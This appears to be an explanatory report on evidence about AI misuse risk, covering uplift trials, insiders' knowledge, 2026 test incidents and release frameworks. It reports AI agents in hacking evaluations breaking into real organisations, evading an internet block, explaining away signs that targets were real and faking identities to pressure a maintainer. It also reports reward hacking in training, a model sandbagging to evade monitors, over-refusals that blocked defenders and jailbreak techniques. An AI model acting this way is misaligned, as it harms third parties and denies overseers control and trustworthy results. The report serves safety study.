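The researchers assigned access to the models at random, so this is unusually good evidence that using a model can change what people think of it. In this trial, using the models made people less impressed, and those without access may have imagined more help than they would have got. But the participants were novices struggling with practical work, and the question was about usefulness, not danger. A tester who reads a helpful-only model's answers without trying them in a laboratory doesn't get the experience that seems to have disappointed these users.

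### Do impressive answers overstate what people can do?

For novices using the models of mid-2025, the answer is mostly yes. In reflections on the Active Site trial published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors notes that o3 had already beaten 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Anyone who judged by such scores would have expected models to make more difference in the laboratory than they did. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27% of the model group and 12% of the control group would complete the core tasks. According to METR, the result led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat.

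A common explanation is that novices lack tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing laboratory work and can't easily get from text. But the models' written advice was also often wrong, so better models could still help novices. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports a reanalysis of the trial by SecureBio and RAND. It examines a task in which participants had to choose pieces of DNA and a method for joining them before doing any work by hand.

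In the original analysis, 56 participants with models appeared to have requested the right materials, but only 12 (21%) finished the task, so practical skill looked like the main obstacle. The new researchers read the participants' notebooks and found that many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the original rate.

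Practical skill still mattered, since 17 people failed after making the right choices. Some of those who chose wrongly might also have failed at the bench even with better advice. But part of the apparent gap between good written answers and laboratory success arose because some answers were convincing but wrong.

Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and cope better with badly written questions. More accurate advice should prevent some of the novices' failures, though it won't give them manual skill. A developer who concluded from the 2025 result that novices will always fail in the laboratory could therefore underestimate the risk from newer models.

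Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also of SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue from long laboratory experience that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic skills, so people in biosecurity may rely too much on attackers' inexperience. The Active Site trial gives this some support, because more than half of the control group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for beginners. But only about 6% of all participants completed the three core tasks, even though they already had a laboratory and materials.

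Wrong answers can also fool experts. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview for Anthropic thought that it helped most where the user knew least. One warned that this impression might arise partly because people struggle to notice errors outside their own field. A developer without biological training could likewise miss a helpful-only model's errors about biology and overestimate how much it knows.

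### Do public models already give much of the same help?

Public models clearly give novices a great deal of help with biology questions answered at a computer. Participants in Zhang and colleagues' study used ordinary safeguarded models and still more than tripled their accuracy. This is good evidence for outsiders' claim that this kind of help is already available.

There is much less evidence on complete, openly harmful plans. In Anthropic's 2025 trial, participants used a model with its safeguards removed, and no group used the public version. The trial therefore doesn't show how much of the 2.53-fold uplift would have remained with the safeguards on. Amazon's repeat test suggests that safeguards can make a difference, at least for people who don't spend weeks trying to defeat them.

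One recent trial did use an existing model as its comparison. Reflection, an AI company, is preparing to release a model called Beam. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of whether an early version of Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did. Participants had five hours to plan how to recreate a dangerous virus in a laboratory, using only the model they had been assigned. This design suits a release decision because it measures what Beam would add to what people can already use.

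Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material help. The trial can't establish that, because everyone in it had a model, so finding no difference could mean that both models help equally or that neither helps. The group was also small, one participant's result was far from the others, and the difference was not statistically significant. The trial is consistent with existing models already giving as much help as Beam, but it is too weak to confirm this.

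Researchers could settle the question by randomly assigning people to use the internet alone, the public version of a model or its helpful-only version for the same harmful planning task. None of the trials described here did this. If the public and helpful-only groups did equally well, developers would have little private knowledge of what the model lets people do. If only the helpful-only group did better than the internet group, developers would have seen a real danger that users of the public version don't see, but the safeguards would also be working as intended.

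### What the trials can miss

Even a well-run trial may be out of date by the time it ends. Four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial, and participants could use GPT-5 for only the last two weeks. The results appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended, and today's models are much stronger. METR says companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while a careful trial takes much longer. It proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the faster automated tests are still a good guide.

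The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a widely used set of biology questions. METR thinks a shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money.

Small trials can also miss the rare people who benefit far more than most from a model's help. If one person in a hundred could use that help to make a working weapon, a group of 77 would have about a 46% chance of including no such person, and a group of ten about a 90% chance. Even if one took part, the group's average would hardly change, though a single successful attacker could cause a catastrophe.

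The people most likely to succeed may not resemble the trial participants. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, argues that researchers should measure uplift separately for different kinds of attacker. Someone working alone may get useful information but lack the skill to act on it. An organised group can combine the information with its members' skills and equipment. A state's specialists are already capable, so they may gain little in relative terms, but a small improvement could matter more in their hands. The review also warns against directly comparing figures from written tests with figures from laboratories, so the gap between Zhang and colleagues' 4.16 and Active Site's 1.42 doesn't measure how much uplift is lost in the laboratory.

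Active Site's trial differed from a real attack in ways that could bias its results in either direction. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, didn't have to obtain materials or avoid attention. But they worked in four-hour sessions for eight weeks, and 40% of those with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. A determined attacker could spend longer and learn to use the model better. METR says it isn't yet clear whether trials overestimate or underestimate real-world effects.

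The largest gap in the evidence is the lack of laboratory trials with skilled biologists. Anthropic's trials with Mythos Preview tested them only on written work, and the large laboratory trial tested only novices. METR expects trials with teams of experts to be much harder, because experts are difficult to recruit and success is harder to define when the work is new. Until someone runs such trials, developers will have to judge what a helpful-only model could do for an experienced scientist from written protocols and expert opinion.

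## What misuse, test incidents and unreleased models show

Uplift trials record what volunteers do with a model under rules that researchers set. Since late 2025, real attacks and tests that went wrong have added evidence from less controlled conditions. Some of it comes from public models, and some from models that only a company's staff and a few outsiders have used. This evidence can help test an argument that insiders know little more about AI than outsiders do.

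### The case against deferring to insiders

Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor's December 2024 essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* argued that a sudden reversal by AI industry insiders was a sign they had been guessing like everyone else. AI company leaders had long said that bigger models would keep getting better. Then news outlets reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all had trouble with their next models, and within about a month many insiders changed their story.

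They accepted that companies have private information, such as test results for unreleased models, but thought it gave insiders "an advantage of at most a few months", because several companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models. A few months is a small advantage in a three-year forecast. They gave little weight to insiders' technical expertise, since universities have as much of it and the future of AI depends at least as much on business and society as on technology. Insiders also have a commercial reason to talk up their company's products.

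Narayanan and colleagues thought that people overestimated insiders' knowledge of safety even more. Insiders had long hinted at alarming secrets, but the whistleblowers who came forward relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else. A footnote limits this claim to knowledge about how safe the models are. The whistleblowers did reveal new facts about how OpenAI handled safety.

The essay is about forecasts, not helpful-only models. A lead of a few months hardly affects a three-year prediction, but it may cover the whole period in which a company tests a model and decides whether to release it. Someone could also doubt that OpenAI's staff can predict the next three years and still think they know better than anyone else what their current model does when it stops refusing.

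### Attacks with the public product

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers used the public model, not a helpful-only one, and got round its safety training by giving it tasks that looked harmless one at a time and by posing as a security firm.

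This is good evidence that determined users could reach dangerous abilities through a public model. But those abilities were limited at the time. Claude sometimes reported finding passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results, just as a tester has to check a helpful-only model's answers.

Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and told the public about two months later. Until then, its staff knew something important about the risk from public models that outsiders didn't, because they had been monitoring customers' accounts. Staff testing a helpful-only model during the same weeks might have seen the hacking ability, but not how attackers were using it through the product.

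Monitoring gives an incomplete picture too. A company can report only the attacks it catches, and it can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers.

### How much effort safeguards resist

In its Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) said its experts had found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested, although some systems had become much harder to break. The experts needed about ten minutes to break one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours to break those of another model released six months later.

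Having to spend seven hours finding a jailbreak would deter most people, and few have the experts' skill. But a group that can attack thirty organisations could do the work in a day. Jailbreaks can also be shared, so many people may use one that a single person found, until the company notices and blocks it. The institute's figures measure how hard it is to find a jailbreak, but they give little indication of how long one keeps working.

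How badly a helpful-only model misleads a developer about the public product depends on the product and the attacker. The assumption that attackers could get everything the helpful-only version offers would have been roughly right for the ten-minute model. For the seven-hour model, it would have been reasonable for well-organised attackers but too pessimistic for casual ones.

### How far ahead unreleased models are

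In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a few companies to help them find flaws in software, but did not release it to the public. Within weeks, Anthropic was investigating a report that someone had gained unauthorised access to the model through one of its suppliers, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*.

In May, AISI tested a newer version of the model. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation that no model had completed before in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had matched it on the first simulation. The restricted model's lead on that test lasted about two months, well within the few months that Narayanan and colleagues allowed for. That still gave the chosen companies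 time to repair some of their software before others had a model as good at attacking it.

Outsiders can learn about some unreleased models from what people do with them. For example, if a company uses one to prove a theorem, a mathematician can check the proof without using the model. But companies can't safely publish a working attack, so outsiders have the least evidence about some of the abilities that matter most for safety.

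One remedy is to give trusted outsiders access to internal models. METR had access to the most capable ones at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. It concluded that AI agents, models that work through long tasks by themselves, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment" inside these companies, in which agents run without people's knowledge, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR needed inside access to reach this finding about the models' safety, a kind of finding that Narayanan and colleagues had thought insiders mostly lacked.

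Companies also learn about safety from training records. In February 2026 Anthropic discarded three days of Mythos Preview's training because the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it stopped changing its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than a tenth of them, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nobody could have learned this just by using the finished model, even a version that didn't refuse requests. The claim that insiders know little more about safety than outsiders looks weaker for 2026 than for 2024, but much of what insiders know has nothing to do with helpful-only models.

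### METR's evidence from inside Anthropic

METR studied Anthropic more closely later in the year to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR spent eleven weeks reviewing test results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and staff surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI.

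The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check most of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to a notice at the start of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it did this because the information could speed up other developers. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic researchers remained quite uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

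When internal models are plotted alongside public ones, progress no longer fits the account of a single jump, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. The public models alone could support that account, as Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Outsiders could also draw the wrong trend from the older models they had, which is a different problem from a delay of a few months. If progress has doubled in speed, a three-month lead now contains as much progress as a six-month lead used to. Narayanan and colleagues could therefore be right about the number of months and still underestimate how much progress happens in them.

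METR's assessment also offers a rough check on how well insiders judge their own situation. Anthropic staff said informally that internal models were making them about twelve times as productive, which sounds exaggerated if the company's models are improving only twice as fast. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why both figures can be right. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence.

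Her calculation starts from the fact that models improve through both more computing power and better methods. If growth in computing power hasn't sped up, better methods must arrive more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. She uses a range of two to three times. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computing power for experiments. She assumes that the two matter equally, so that:

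rate of discovery = √(research work × computing power for experiments)

With no extra computing power for experiments, doubling the rate of discovery takes 2² = 4 times as much research work, and tripling it takes 3² = 9 times. Researchers also use up the easier discoveries sooner, so they need to do even more work, and Cotra settles on about ten times as much.

That is close to what the staff said, but it doesn't confirm their figure. Cotra calls her estimate very uncertain, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough if researchers' work matters more than experiments. But the calculation shows that the staff's impression is compatible with METR's estimate, so the size of their figure alone is no reason to dismiss it as hype.

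Cotra considered METR's assessment the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. Mowshowitz changed his mind only slightly, because company insiders had been saying for some time that progress was speeding up. He notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If METR's central estimate is right, people who believed the insiders were more accurate than those who discounted them. This counts against the advice to stop deferring to insiders, although METR's range is wide enough to include Greenblatt's figure.

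### The public and private versions of one estimate

Outsiders who wanted to defer to Anthropic had to rely on what it chose to publish. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's best estimate in a private version of the report was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

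The difference between 1.97 and 2 means little in practice, but it mattered here because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the earlier rate of progress. METR, working from largely the same private data as Anthropic, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. Unlike Anthropic, it thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold.

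Narayanan and colleagues would expect a company to slant its public statements to suit its commercial interests. The August wording made progress sound slightly slower than the private report did, whereas promoting the product would mean making progress sound faster. But a company may also have reasons to seem less dangerous, so outsiders who know only that it has an incentive can't tell which way to correct its claims.

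### Tests that reached real companies

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills. Hugging Face had announced the break-in the week before without knowing which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The models, working as agents, had been looking for ways to cheat on the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents joined the attack, although they recognised in their written reasoning that it was out of bounds.

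Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three outside organisations, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In the most serious case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. In another, it published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran within about an hour.

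The UK institute made a third disclosure in August. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. That person refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

The models in these tests had different safeguards missing.

| Who was testing | Models involved | State of the safeguards | Internet access |
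|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal-only model | Reduced refusals of hacking requests; no production classifiers | Blocked, but the models got round the block |
| Anthropic, with an outside partner | Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model | No classifiers or monitoring; safety training still in place | Open by mistake |
| AISI | Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | The developers' cybersecurity classifiers off | Open on purpose |

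Anthropic's models were not helpful-only. OpenAI's were closer because they refused fewer hacking requests, but refusing less in one field doesn't mean a model complies with everything. These incidents are therefore better evidence about models without their outer safeguards than about strictly helpful-only models.

### What the incidents show about ability

OpenAI's case is the strongest evidence of ability because the models found previously unknown flaws and got into a working company's systems, which can be harder than a simulated attack. An internal-only model, which outsiders could not test, did most of this. According to OpenAI's technical report, that model was similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol, but the company had trained it to be unusually persistent and to work with other agents.

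GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and some of its agents reached Hugging Face's internal systems. A version of a model that customers can use was therefore capable of some of this once OpenAI had reduced its safeguards. But agents were sharing what they found, so the success of Sol's agents doesn't show what Sol could have achieved alone.

Anthropic's cases reveal less about ability, because Claude used only basic techniques against poorly protected systems. They reveal more about how models behave when nobody has asked them to attack a real target. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. Opus 4.7 continued after writing in its reasoning that the target was real. Mythos 5 considered that it might be on the real internet, then decided again that it was in a simulation. The internal model, which was the newest, stopped when it concluded that its target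 was real. Anthropic warns that three incidents are too few to show that newer models behave better.

### What the missing safeguards changed

Both companies concluded that the safeguards on their public products would have helped. Anthropic said its safeguards would have blocked what Claude did. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software around its coding product could reduce the models' tendency to attack out-of-bounds systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. A second AI model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones in each record OpenAI examined.

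A developer who judged the public product by what happened to Hugging Face would probably overestimate the product's risk. But the companies ran or described these checks after the event and have an interest in the result. The number of users also matters. If the public product is a hundred times less likely to misbehave on a task than the model in the incident, but people give it a thousand times as many such tasks, it will misbehave ten times as often in total.

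Safeguards on the public product reduce the risk from internal use only if staff apply them internally too. OpenAI and Anthropic had switched theirs off to measure the models' full ability. This gave testers a clearer view of the models but also made the models more dangerous to test.

### How far test conditions explain the behaviour

The test conditions encouraged the models to look for workarounds. OpenAI's test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. These unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. OpenAI also let the agents work for much longer than its customers can, and found that the longer they worked, the more likely they were to join in. AISI's instructions sometimes wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution. But in some runs, AISI's agents broke the rules even though they had everything they needed.

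The results also varied enormously between tests. AISI found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, while Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Part of the difference is that AISI counted failed attempts too, while Anthropic counted only successful break-ins. AISI's runs also involved one especially hard challenge with open internet access, whereas most of Anthropic's tests had no internet connection. Developers can't infer from either figure how often a model would do this in ordinary use.

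The models are hard to compare even within AISI's test. Of the 35 runs that used GPT-5.6 Sol, one was among the ten with incidents. If the other nine all involved Mythos 5, they made up about a fifth of its 43 runs. But the runs were not independent, because most of the incidents came from one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values. By the end of August, it still blamed its operations but also named two faults in the models. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so its staff knew about them before the incidents but had not protected their tests against them.

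### Warnings that insiders missed

In several cases, the staff running these tests were not cautious enough. If working with less restricted models made people exaggerate danger, they would probably have been especially cautious.

On June 27, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by agents in the hacking test. On-call staff traced it to the test and advised that there was no need to stop. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken over an internal software service. They fixed the problem and restarted the tests on July 7. The activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day. OpenAI now says some early signs could have prompted a faster response.

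Outsiders also noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Hugging Face announced it on July 16. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its data was affected. OpenAI's staff didn't find evidence that their own agents might be responsible until July 20.

AISI staff had long given models open internet access in hacking tests. They judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and, by AISI's account, did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as the models improved. This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work that spring, but it admits that this effort overlooked its tests, especially outside ones.

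These examples show that close contact with powerful, lightly restricted models doesn't reliably make people overestimate risk, but they don't prove that it made anyone complacent. At OpenAI, the people who knew about the agents' unusual activity had not made its importance clear to the leaders who handled incidents, so poor communication may explain as much as familiarity does. The examples also come from investigations of known failures, and staff may have responded well to many other warnings that nobody wrote about.

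### Refusals that blocked the defenders

After the break-in, Hugging Face's staff had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. They tried to use American companies' models, but the models' safeguards blocked them, according to PromptArmor's *How OpenAI Hacked Hugging Face*. They turned to GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The software developer Simon Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

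For this task, the public did have access to a capable model, though not from the companies with the strictest safeguards. Reconstructing an attack from records is different from carrying one out, so this isn't evidence that GLM 5.2 could have broken into Hugging Face. The episode also shows that an ordinary user's experience can mislead, since someone who saw only the refusals could have concluded that the American models lacked the ability to do the job.

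Developers who work with unrestricted models may see clearly what safeguards are meant to prevent, but they may also underestimate how often safeguards obstruct legitimate work, because their models never refuse them by mistake. After the incident, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work.

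## How helpful-only results enter evaluation plans and release decisions

After a company finds something alarming in a helpful-only model, it goes through several more steps before deciding whether to release the product. At each step, staff can correct a distorted view of the risk or carry it forward.

### From a test score to a release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical capability threshold. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry, for example, if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat. The decision then goes roughly as follows:

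1. **Choose a version.** Staff test one that almost never refuses the test questions for safety reasons, which may mean building a separate helpful-only model.
2. **Draw out its best work.** They use the strongest settings and the best tools available. If OpenAI plans to publish the model's parameters, they may also train it further, as an attacker could.
3. **Compare the results with the threshold.** The automated tests have warning scores that OpenAI sets in advance. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, reads the results and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. It can also ask for slower work first, such as expert testing or laboratory studies.
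4. **Choose safeguards.** Staff list the ways the harm could come about. For each one they pick safeguards, a way to measure them and a minimum level of effectiveness.
5. **Test the safeguards.** A second report covers how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains. The committee recommends release, more testing or stronger safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

The helpful-only result matters most in the third step. By the fifth step, OpenAI needs to know what happens when people try to misuse the product, and testing a helpful-only model can't show that because the model has no refusals to get around. If staff keep the two reports separate, a tester who confuses the unrestricted model with the product should do little to distort the final estimate.

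The fourth step offers less protection because someone has to think of the ways harm could occur. A tester who has watched the model do one frightening thing may think of that first and miss others.

The leaders who make the decision may never have used the helpful-only model. A written report is less vivid than weeks of conversation with the model, so it may reduce any exaggeration by the testers. But leaders who rely on reports miss whatever the testers leave out, which was part of the problem at NASA.

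### How Astra got through

OpenAI went through these steps with GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. On August 7 it determined that the model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches that threshold if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal.

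OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company did not wait until it was sure before requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools and applying its strictest security rules to work with the model. Many training and testing jobs stopped until staff could move them to more secure systems. The monitoring alone takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it covers.

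OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on September 1 that, after more tests, the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI released the model two days later, after also testing its safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes jailbreak attempts by people inside and outside the company, automated attacks, and checks that jailbreaks found in earlier rounds no longer worked. It calls Astra significantly harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol but gives no success rate for the attackers, so readers can't infer how risky the product is from what the model can do.

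It is hard to say how much of OpenAI's caution that summer came from test results. The company also paused one kind of training for two weeks, and it said it was slowing down because of both the evidence about Astra and the break-in at Hugging Face. The break-in was the sort of vivid event that might make people overestimate a risk, but it was also evidence that OpenAI's controls had failed.

In 2025 OpenAI said it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it was still planning the update on August 18, eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had already criticized the framework for generally not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. A helpful-only result can therefore trigger the requirement for safeguards, but the standard they must meet is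 still largely a matter of judgment.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to document their safety case before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. If OpenAI follows this, evidence about a model's dangerous abilities will affect whether training continues, as well as whether the model is released. The decision to continue training would come long before there is a product with safeguards to test.

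### Ruling danger out

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required Anthropic to show that a new model was far enough below each threshold. If it couldn't, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold and strengthen its safeguards. This requirement is the main argument for testing a helpful-only version, because a low score from a model that keeps refusing does little to show that the model is below the threshold.

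Such a rule can make a company take precautions against a danger it thinks is unlikely. Suppose that safeguards cost 1 unit, that releasing a dangerous model without them would cost 50, and that they would prevent all of the harm. Safeguards are then worth adding whenever:

chance that the model is dangerous × 50 > 1

A company should add the safeguards if it thinks the chance of needing them is above 2%. A company that puts the chance at 10% expects to lose 5 units by doing nothing, so it should add them even though it is 90% sure it doesn't need them.

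If the company does this with ten such models, about nine of the precautions will turn out to be unnecessary, even if the staff's 10% estimate was right. The staff were cautious because missing a real danger would have been fifty times as bad as taking an unnecessary precaution. An outsider who counted nine false alarms might wrongly conclude that they had overestimated the danger.

A precautionary classification can distort people's view of risk when they forget it was a precaution. In a November 2025 comparison of companies' tests, the Future of Life Institute wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5 "is treated as" High capability in biology and chemistry. That wording carefully describes a decision made under uncertainty, but after a few retellings it can easily become "GPT-5 is highly dangerous". New staff who learn the label before they see the evidence could form a distorted belief without ever using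 a helpful-only model.

Cautious choices can also compound. A company might test its least restricted version, count refusals as correct answers, set its warning line below the real threshold, and treat a score near that line as if it were above it. Each choice is defensible, but the resulting risk assessment may be far from anyone's best guess.

One remedy is to report the early warning separately from the company's best guess so that readers can tell them apart, as Google DeepMind did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its framework sets an alert threshold below each dangerous capability level. According to the same comparison, Gemini crossed the alert threshold for the first level of help with cyberattacks but had not reached the level itself.

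Even with cautious rules, developers can underestimate risk, because tests may not bring out everything a model can do. OpenAI also found that Astra, when pushed to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform on tests without being caught, and a margin of caution doesn't help much when the score is false.

### What the current policies require

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, is much less specific than its predecessor. It requires a public Risk Report every three to six months covering the evidence about each model's abilities and the safeguards in place. It doesn't specify which version of a model Anthropic must test. Anthropic does test helpful-only models, but it could stop without breaking the policy.

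Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what counts as one. But Anthropic must share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which gives staff who know the model well a chance to disagree.

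OpenAI's framework is firmer about which version of the model to test, calling for one with almost no safety refusals. Both companies keep a lot of discretion over outside access. OpenAI will work with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Anthropic's outside reviewers receive an almost complete Risk Report and can publish their criticisms, but the policy gives them no right to use the model. They would judge Anthropic's account of the helpful-only results without being able to repeat the tests.

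The safety chapter of the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI goes further on access. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For monitoring after release, signatories agree to give independent evaluators the version with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only model if one exists. Models that count as at least as safe as one already assessed are exempt. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the code and a similar Californian law.

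The policies also affect how much a company can rely on the claim that public models already reveal the same capabilities. OpenAI's High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons compares it with the best AI models of 2023. A model can therefore cross either threshold even if a rival's product has offered the same help for a year.

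The claim can still affect the choice of safeguards. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker protection, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but its safeguards must remain stronger than the rival's. It must first confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change publicly. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve a Risk Report if comparisons with rivals weigh heavily in the decision to go ahead. A comparison of two helpful-only models would be the wrong evidence for these decisions, because the relevant question is what people can do with the rival's actual product.

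Anthropic also treats its staff's access as a possible source of danger. It recommends that, once AI can automate AI research, all companies in the industry should be able to stop even malicious insiders from causing a catastrophe, and should account for internal tools that have fewer restrictions than the product. Anthropic doesn't promise to follow these recommendations if other companies don't.

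### Which companies report helpful-only tests

Few companies have reported testing a helpful-only model. The Future of Life Institute compared seven developers in July 2025 and eight that November.

| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | tested a helpful-only model | used helpful-only versions in biology tests |
| OpenAI | tested a helpful-only model | no helpful-only version listed |
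| Google DeepMind | none mentioned | no helpful-only version listed |
| Meta | none mentioned | tests mentioned, with few details |
| xAI | no tests reported | tested the released version |
| DeepSeek | no tests reported | no tests mentioned |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | no tests reported | tested the released version |
| Alibaba | not included | no tests mentioned |

The institute was summarising long documents, so the blank in OpenAI's November entry may be an omission rather than a sign that OpenAI had stopped using helpful-only models. The 2026 system cards for Mythos 5 and Astra show that both companies still use them.

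Tests of the released version apply to the product people use, but if that version refused the dangerous questions, the results may reflect its refusals more than its knowledge. The institute also listed Anthropic and OpenAI as having run their final tests on the version they released, so a company can test both a helpful-only model and the released version.

Even companies that publish a lot leave out details that readers need. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with a checklist for good reporting and found that none did well at listing the conditions used to draw out the model's abilities. Without those conditions, an outsider can't tell whether one model scored higher than another because it had more knowledge, refused less or had more time.

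These gaps make it hard to generalize about AI developers. If staff at most companies don't test helpful-only models, exposure to these models can't be distorting those companies' decisions, though a lack of exposure might be.

### When experts' impressions decide

Test scores often can't establish whether a model has the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos 5.1 could replace the rare expertise needed to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. Under its policy, a model can do this if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Nobody can test that directly, so Anthropic relied mainly on experts who worked with the model, mostly its helpful-only version, and assessed its ideas, strategic judgment and technical advice.

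They found it inadequate, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Independent reviewers who read the published evidence agreed that it probably hadn't, but were uneasy that so much depended on so few experts. The main evaluations may have involved fewer than ten, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons.

A panel of three experts can easily miss a minority view. Suppose 30% of qualified chemists would consider the model a serious help. The chance that a random panel of three would include none of them is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. With ten, it would be about 3%. Real panels aren't random, since a company chooses people it knows and trusts. Experts who discuss the model with one another may also end up agreeing.

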